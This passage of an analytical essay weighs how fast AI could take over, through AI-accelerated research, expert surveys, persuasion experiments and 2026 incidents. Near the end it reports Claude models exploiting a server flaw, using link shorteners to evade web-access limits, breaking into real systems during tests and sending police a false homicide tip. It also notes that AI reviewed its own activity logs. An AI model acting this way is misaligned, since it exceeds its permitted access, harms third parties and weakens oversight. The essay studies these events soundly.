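Each of their eight tasks is an AI research problem with a limit of 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI coder, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coder and the same limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best expert attempt was the standard for judging the models.

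A model scores 2 if it matches the best expert's results using half as much computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This looks like the kind of acceleration that a fast takeoff would need, but another measure from the same experiment shows none. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and measured only the quality of the final results, the best models' scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. AI has rapidly become better at reaching an expert's result with less computing time, and has improved more steadily at getting a better result. Experiments that need less computing time would loosen the computing bottleneck in the loop, but reaching superintelligence would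 also take discoveries that the best experts hadn't made.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model. The chance that improving research taste alone could make the loop explosive rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend will continue and that their tasks resemble research at the leading companies. Their tasks have quick feedback and clear scores, and the model doesn't have to choose the problem. The experiment also provides little evidence about takeover, since two other AI systems checked what passed between the model and the coder.

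### Whether progress has already accelerated

If AI is already speeding up its own development, the effect should show up in the overall rate of AI progress. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, but that average can't show whether progress sped up during that time, and the scale's units are arbitrary.

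Epoch AI also looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability, including the index, and found it in three. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. The fourth, a test of machine learning without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data to detect any reliably. Faster progress in programming could strengthen the loop even if AI's other abilities lagged.

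The most direct evidence comes from METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, which included internal data on unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

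Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't examine the strongest case for or against the conclusion.

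Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could also fit a story in which Anthropic made one big step with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. A single step could come from one good idea, while a feedback loop should keep producing improvements. The unreleased internal models fit a feedback loop better, but they cover only about a year.

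Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both bigger training runs and better software. If each had contributed half, then for overall progress to double while training runs grow at their old pace, software has to improve three times as fast (1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3). If software had contributed two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast (1 + 2 becomes 1 + 5). Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution.

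If labour only partly replaces computing power, as in the middle column of the earlier table, this takes the square of that increase, or four to nine times as much research labour. Ideas also get harder to find as the company uses them up faster, so Cotra estimates today's figure at roughly ten, as if Anthropic's researchers did ten days' work each day. Staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

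By the same figures, a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the overall rate of progress. A twelvefold increase would make software research about 3.5 times as fast if labour partly replaces chips, and about 2.4 times as fast if chips are a strong bottleneck. METR's estimate is too uncertain to distinguish between these two cases. The difference would be much larger at a hundredfold increase, 10 times as fast versus 3.3 times, but no company has reached that level yet.

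Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three links and draws a more cautious conclusion than Cotra. Better AI has added much more research labour than he expected. That labour has also sped up progress without faster growth in computing power, which rules out the view that the slower input alone sets the pace. But a bottleneck could still plausibly appear later, and he always thought this kind was the most likely. The last link, from more research to better AI, seems only slightly stronger than he had thought.

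Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than he did before, but says that what happens afterwards "could go either way." That seems right, because the evidence shows that AI already speeds up AI research substantially, but the case for an explosion depends on the feedback loop staying as strong once people are no longer involved. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks society couldn't handle.

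Faster research is not necessarily dangerous, and METR assessed speed and danger separately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

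### Chips, power, factories and robots

A shortage of electricity wouldn't stop the software loop directly, since better software does more work with the same power. A data centre that runs one million AI researchers could run 32 million after software efficiency doubled five times. But it would still have the same number of chips for experiments and training runs. If the next advance appeared only in a training run ten times larger than any before, the company would have to wait for more chips and the power to run them.

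AI could speed up that part as well, by designing better chips and then helping to make more of them. These loops are slower because a new chip design takes months to manufacture and an advanced chip factory takes years to build, while a company can put a new algorithm into use within days. The factory also needs extremely precise machines from a few specialised suppliers. Better planning could shorten these delays, but somebody would still have to build the factory and install the equipment.

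Robots could eventually do this work and build more robots, so their number would grow exponentially. A million capable robots would become a billion in ten years if their number doubled every year, or in two and a half years if it doubled every three months. Superintelligence might greatly reduce the doubling time, but the first generation of robots would still have to come from factories that people had built.

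These limits would matter less for a takeover if Kokotajlo is right that an AI could gain political power before it speeds up the economy. A jump in software could then give an AI or its owners a decisive strategic advantage long before AI transformed industry. However, intelligence and access to computers would have to be enough to defeat people who still controlled the power stations.

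## What surveys and individual forecasts say

Several groups have asked experts how likely an AI catastrophe is and what would cause it. None of the larger surveys included a question about whether people would lose control in a week or over thirty years, so the results are only indirect evidence about speed. A few researchers have published their own estimates for particular paths to catastrophe. These address speed more directly, but each reflects one person's judgement.

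### What would cause a catastrophe

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) was an early attempt to compare the paths. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues sent the survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability of five scenarios and of "other scenarios". Clarke and colleagues didn't ask how quickly people would lose control, but some of the scenario descriptions imply an answer.

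| Scenario | Description | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. | Sudden |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Training accidentally produces many influence-seeking AI systems, which fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. | Gradual, with a sudden end |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future. | Gradual |
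| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic. | Unclear |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe. | Unclear |

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. Individual estimates varied widely. The middle half of those for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. Most respondents were also unsure of their own estimates, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

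In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since they started working in the field. This may not be evidence for a gradual takeover, because the scenario combines a single AI, hostile goals and a quick rise to power. Somebody who came to expect a hundred AI systems to seize power together in a week would also have lowered their estimate. Others may have moved their probability to war or misuse. Clarke and colleagues warn that respondents may have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first, and may still find a fast takeoff as plausible as ever. The 69% figure also doesn't show how far the estimates fell. After a drop from 60% to 40%, "Superintelligence" could still be the scenario a respondent considers most likely.

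Only part 1 of *What failure looks like* describes a loss of control that is gradual to the end, and its median was no higher than the others'. The answers also don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher who thought the chance was 1% could have divided it up in the same way as one who thought it was 80%. The survey's definition of a catastrophe was also very broad. As a reader pointed out, it technically included a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented had it been built in time.

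### Estimates for particular paths

Andrew Critch, who described the gradual path of "industrial dehumanisation", is one of the few people to have estimated separate probabilities for a sudden and a gradual route to extinction. In 2024, Critch gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, and a further 50% chance that people would survive this stage but gradually hand over the Earth to AI and then die out.

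| | Loss of control of early AGI | Gradual handover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of extinction by this path | 35% | 50% |
| When extinction most likely becomes inevitable | By 2030 | 2030 to 2040 |
| When the last people die | Before 2040 | 2040 to 2050 |

The two paths don't overlap, so the total chance of extinction is 85%. If humanity dies out because of AI, the chance that it happened gradually is 50/85, or about 59%. The gradual path looks even more important if humanity survives the first danger. By Critch's numbers, humanity has a 65% chance of getting through early AGI without extinction, and in 50/65 of those cases, or about 77%, the handover kills everyone later.

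This gradual takeover would still be very quick. Critch thought AGI would most likely arrive before the end of 2029, so the handover would usually pass the point of no return within about ten years and kill the last people within about twenty. The 59% is therefore not evidence for a transfer of control lasting thirty or forty years. Critch also separates the two paths by when people lose control, whatever kills them afterwards. If an early AGI seized power and then slowly polluted the planet until nobody could live on it, Critch would count that under the 35%. The figures come from Critch's years of AI research and private forecasting practice, and there is no published model that others could check.

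David Duvenaud gave Wiblin a similar estimate, a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, but it measures something different. By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values has been lost, even if people are still alive in some form. He also counts a future in which competition replaces humanity with more successful beings, including fairly interesting ones. He said his estimate would be only 5–10% if he thought such a future was good. Someone who shared all his predictions but not his values could therefore give a much lower number. Wiblin asked how the risk divided between a sudden and a gradual loss of control, but Duvenaud gave only the total.

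In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson guesses that total disempowerment by aligned AI is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from concentrated power or misaligned AI. That makes it 1/11 of the total, or about 9%, which seems to contradict Critch's 59% for a gradual path. Much of the difference comes from the categories, since Davidson's 9% leaves out a gradual takeover by slightly misaligned AI and a gradual process that leaves a few people in charge. But the two also disagree about how powerful people would act. Critch expects some of them to accept humanity's replacement even if their AI obeys them, while Davidson expects the people at the top to protect themselves.

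Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) estimates how long the world would have between AGI and the point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this period lasts less than three years, 50% that it lasts less than ten and 75% that it lasts less than fifty. A 50% chance of more than a decade is unusually high for someone who takes the danger seriously. However, the estimate covers only the time before people become vulnerable. A takeover might still last only a day after forty years of safety, or the AI might never attempt one.

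Alexander thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in another way, such as a dictatorship or a nuclear war. The combined chance is 44% (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%). His usual figure for "doom" is 20%, so he can sound fairly optimistic or quite pessimistic depending on which outcomes one counts.

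### How fast AI will improve

Surveys provide more evidence about the speed of takeoff. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It asked them to suppose that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years later, and a 60% chance thirty years later. This suggests that most AI researchers expected takeoff to take many years or even decades.

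Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about the argument that if AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong.

Answers in the same survey depended heavily on how the question was asked. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human *tasks* by 2047, but for all human *occupations* the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. For tasks, respondents who named the year by which they expected a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who estimated the chance for particular years put it 34 years away.

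METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) is a much smaller study that covers acceleration in more detail. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. To count, AI would have to improve as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured in effective compute. The specialists' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The forecast is still open because the last two-year period that could count is 2027 to 2028.

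The two groups' forecasts were closer when they assumed that AI could already beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, with medians of 20.5% for the specialists and 18% for the superforecasters. But they still disagreed about how the acceleration would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a year in which world energy use doubles or halves. The specialists' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects, so they could accept a fast takeoff without expecting a sudden upheaval. There were only eight specialists, however, so replacing one or two of them might have changed the result.

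Under Paul Christiano's economic test, AI takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. By 2025, about 220 people had forecast this on the prediction site Metaculus, in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018), and they gave a slow takeoff a 57% chance. Christiano has put the chance of a slow takeoff at about 70%, while Daniel Kokotajlo has put the chance of a fast one at about 70%.

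The 57% can't be the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050. In *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, WilliamKiely (2020) asked whether any such doubling would happen before 2050, and 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. A slow takeoff requires such a doubling, so its chance can't be higher. Either the first group was also considering later dates, or the two groups disagreed.

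### How likely people are to lose control

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

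This survey groups the pathways together, so a sudden seizure of power by AI, a gradual handover and a deadly pandemic would all count. Respondents also had different ideas of disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no present-day humans were around. By that definition, a complete handover to AI that respects people's wishes wouldn't count as disempowerment.

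When asked which dangers deserved more work, 73% of attendees wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power, while the average answer on takeover by misaligned AI leaned slightly towards less effort. These answers don't show which danger the attendees thought was greater, because a person could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think it already gets a large enough share of the money.

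*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical experts in American national security. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey between April and July 2026, 33% expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. In the Institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili says respondents are "very confident" that AI will escape human control within that time. The 33% figure doesn't support this, since the other two thirds did not expect it.

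A loss of control within ten years could happen in one day or unfold over all ten years. According to the foreword to the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, experts don't agree on what form a loss of control would take, or even on whether anyone would see it before it mattered. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

Other forecasts are of mass deaths caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their estimates for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if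 progress is rapid.

Some forecasters said that rapid progress would leave less time to adapt, which supports the idea that speed itself is dangerous. But the two scenarios also differ in how capable AI becomes. In the slow scenario, AI is only a good assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The fivefold difference may therefore come mostly from the stronger AI.

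Death tolls are also a poor measure of takeover. People could lose all influence over the future while living comfortably, and the Forecasting Research Institute would not count that as a catastrophe. Even a violent takeover might leave many survivors. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI takes over, about half the people alive would die on average, with around a 25% chance of human extinction.

Adding up risks from different lists doesn't work either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts gave each of 18 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If each chance were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent (1 minus 0.9 to the power of 18), but only 10% if all 18 described the same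 disaster. The actual chance must be somewhere between the two, because one cyberattack could belong to several areas.

### Who answers, and how well they predict

Most people who make a career in AI safety already think AI is dangerous and likely to become powerful soon. One critic of the Summit survey guessed that the invitees represented only about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Before the meeting, the organisers had also recommended essays about AI-enabled seizures of power, although they believe many attendees answered the survey before reading them.

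The effect of choosing different respondents is easy to see in forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

| Respondents | Survey date | Median year for AGI or something similar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| 59 Summit attendees | February 2026 | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
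| 111 national security experts | April–July 2026 | 2032 |

Definitions explain some of the differences, but probably not the biggest ones. The Summit survey required AI and robots that could do more than 90% of all jobs, including physical ones, while LEAP's question covered only non-physical work. The Summit's date should therefore be later, but it is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Taking this into account widens the gap, because it moves the date by which AGI is as likely as not from 2050 to roughly 2057.

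Individual forecasters are often very unsure as well. In January 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence at 10% by 2027 and at 90% only by 2195. A single median date hides the possibility of both a very fast takeoff and one that lasts for generations.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five of 15 problems, but the forecast was still far off. In spring 2026, the experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours.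 Before that survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

Some forecasts are also easy to misread. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats LEAP's claim that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the panel had been asked what percentage of its members would later choose "rapid" as the best description. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after critics noticed the error.

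The errors haven't always gone in the same direction. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from a similar survey in 2016, and 15 had moved later. The recent misses are a good reason to expect AGI earlier than LEAP's 2050, but they are much weaker evidence about how people would lose control. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on programming tests may have correctly predicted, or even overestimated, how quickly governments and companies will give AI power.

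## Whether societies would notice a drift toward machine control

A gradual takeover would give people years to respond, but only if they noticed it before the point of no return. To do that, they would need to see a measurable change, agree at least roughly that AI was the cause, and have sources of information that AI hadn't already shaped.

People could notice every part of a drift toward machine control without noticing the overall change. A town's residents may know that AI screens job applicants, marks school essays and drafts the council's budget, yet never ask how much people in the town still decide. Even if they did ask, some might be happy with how much AI decides.

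### Why slow harms are harder to see

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that safety research neglects harms that build up through everyday use. A nuclear war or an engineered plague is easy to picture, and an inspector can copy and study a dangerous chatbot answer, but a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such record. The causes of gradual harms are also hard to establish. If someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be the cause, or the person may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Researchers also have to decide what to measure, for how long and against what starting point.

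In one example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, until the person finds other views harder to consider. A reviewer who read any single answer would approve it. The same could happen in a ministry that accepts a sensible AI recommendation every day for ten years.

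Averages can hide harm too. Li and colleagues cite research in which social media use went with better moods for some teenagers, worse moods for others and little or no difference for the rest. If the first two groups were about the same size, the average would show little or no effect.

The comparison with social media suggests harms to investigate, but it doesn't prove that AI causes them. An argument about invisible harm can explain away any lack of evidence, so someone who predicts a drift that nobody will see should also be able to say what would count against it. Social media is a mixed precedent, because many people did notice that something was wrong but still disagree about how much of it the platforms caused.

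### Missing office jobs

Employment is probably the best place to look for a measurable sign, because governments have counted jobs for decades. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a finding by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million.

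Most of these workers were never hired rather than laid off, which makes the loss easier to overlook. A worker who loses a job knows the date and the employer, and may complain to a union or a newspaper, but nobody is notified when a company decides not to advertise a job.

Some of the evidence points to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the whole economy. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) adds that the main white-collar sectors kept increasing their output as their workforce shrank. This would be expected if software were replacing staff, but also if companies had hired too many people and then managed without the extra staff.

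The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, since employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022 by one count and in April 2023 by another. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) reports on a study that found AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment.

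Even the size of the gap depends on which period of past growth is used as the baseline. According to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), these sectors added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023. If that had continued for another three and a half years, there would be about 2.1 million more jobs than at the peak instead of 700,000 fewer, a gap of roughly 2.8 million. But that decade includes the pandemic boom, so the baseline is probably too high.

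Better statistics would help only up to a point. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that it is surprisingly hard to determine exactly who is unemployed, and researchers have to do that before they can ask whether people lost their jobs because of AI. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* finds that the standard figures also don't fully capture the jobs new technologies create.

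The change in employment can be measured, but there is no agreement on its cause, and it doesn't show whether people are losing control. A country could lose millions of office jobs while its voters stayed in charge, or it could keep everyone employed approving decisions they don't understand.

### Whether people could trust what they read

People who suspected a drift would increasingly get their information about it from AI. Two large experiments in 2026 tested how far AI can change people's minds.

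*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. AI still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than these debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

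AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. People were persuaded by the number of factual claims, whether or not the claims were accurate, and mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones. A company that wanted to reassure the public about AI could therefore do so with a large amount of weak evidence.

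Among participants who answered again, typically ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation about a particular subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a chatbot secretly trying to persuade its users. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

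| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues had added features to encourage talk about the economy. The mentions were also brief, and people who received more of them didn't change their minds more. Users sensed that something was wrong, and were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it after the study.

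A small effect could matter if it kept adding up. At 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks, hidden persuasion would take about 20 months to match the effect of one open conversation. But weekly surveys during the experiment gave no clear sign that the effect was growing.

These results make it less likely that an AI company could secretly talk a whole country into accepting machine control, but they don't rule it out. The chatbot followed a deliberately restrained instruction, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive. The experiment also tested only arguments that the chatbot added, while a slanted assistant might sway people more by leaving things out. Someone who asks for a summary of the week's economic news won't notice bias if the summary leaves out a report. Velez and colleagues could detect such a small shift only because they had a comparison group that used an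 ordinary chatbot. If most people used assistants with the same slant, researchers might have no such group.

Even accurate information might not stop a gradual takeover, because people could have good reasons for each decision they hand over.

### A public that reacts

Jedlička thinks the picture of an unsuspecting public is wrong. In an August 2026 paper, he criticizes gradual scenarios for technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society merely adapts.

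People have often fought back against new machines. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow, because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

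People also don't need to agree on a cause before they act. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, Jedlička argues, whether AI caused a company's layoffs matters less than whom the public blames. By this reasoning, the missing office jobs could turn people against AI long before economists settle the question. But a movement that blames the wrong cause may collapse. If interest rates fell and hiring recovered, people might conclude that the whole worry about AI had been a mistake.

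Jedlička proposes that a "social singularity" can come before the "technological singularity", the arrival of AI so advanced that it transforms the world. A social singularity happens when the mere expectation of such AI changes society enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern it. This may even prevent the technology from arriving. A prediction that AI will take over could therefore defeat itself by frightening people into stopping AI. Protests and delays count as a social singularity only if they change AI's course.

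Events in September 2026 partly tested whether societies would notice such a drift. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and, in a post on X, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited other senators to a briefing on the dangers.

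This supports Jedlička's claim that fear of a future technology can stir people before it exists. Millions of people were suddenly arguing about superintelligence even though it had not harmed anyone. But Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known figures had publicly given similar odds years earlier. People reacted when an insider resigned, so a society can ignore public information for a long time and then respond to it within days.

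The debate was also mainly about sudden dangers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes engineered weapons, attacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown. Li and colleagues would predict this focus, since a machine that kills everyone is much easier to picture than a slow loss of influence. People who are watching for an attack may not object when their city council starts to follow an AI's advice on everything.

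Axios also remarked that Americans were already turning against AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres, which is better evidence that people notice gradual change. People noticed these slow changes because they cost money or were visible at the edge of town. Losing a say in decisions may do neither, so people may be less likely to notice it.

Whether September 2026 was the start of a social singularity depends on the laws and agreements that followed. The argument was easy to dismiss, and some people took Hubinger's post for a marketing stunt because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Hinton has called such probabilities wild guesses, so the public had to rely on the conflicting instincts of experts rather than on a measurement.

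Jedlička gives several caveats to his argument. Revolts are hard to predict, and a government that suppresses one may strengthen the existing order for decades. Societies have often corrected their mistakes in time, but that may have been luck. A gradual loss of control might also continue for years before unrest suddenly interrupts it. Some people may also become fond of AI. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. Adults who grew up with such companions might see the drift and not want to stop it.

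He argues persuasively that the public won't stay passive, but he is less convincing about what its reactions would achieve. The machine-breakers of 1811 knew what was happening to them, and power looms spread anyway.

### Small incidents as warning shots

A dramatic failure could alert people without any statistics, but the incidents of 2026 were small. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which its model Claude had done things on the internet that it shouldn't have. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and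 said the effects had been minimal.

An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. The company told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*), 81 days after the tip.

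Another incident took even longer to come to light. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of Claude's activity. The search missed a set of records that showed a fourth break-in, from January, and staff discovered them in August while preparing material for METR.

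Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that might involve internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases and no others as serious. Reviewing the 9.2 million records by hand, at one a minute, would have taken 77 people a year, so the company's use of AI is understandable. But people therefore learned how an AI had behaved largely from the same company's AI. If Claude tended to overlook a certain kind of misconduct in its own work, it might overlook it in the review as well.

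The long delays don't prove that a dangerous act would go unnoticed. A false tip that harms nobody is easy to miss, while a hospital whose computers stopped working would complain the same day. On the other hand, Claude doesn't seem to have tried to hide the tip, whereas an AI deliberately gathering influence would avoid harming people or leaving obvious traces.

In response to the incidents, Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced AI agents and asked outside testers to commit to a set of safety practices. These changes are sensible, but they are also the kind of small fixes that Christiano feared would leave people as dependent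 on AI as before.

Specialists with far more access than the public can't settle the matter either. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's mid-2026 models was low, but in October it judged that the company's risk report was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment.

### How long noticing takes
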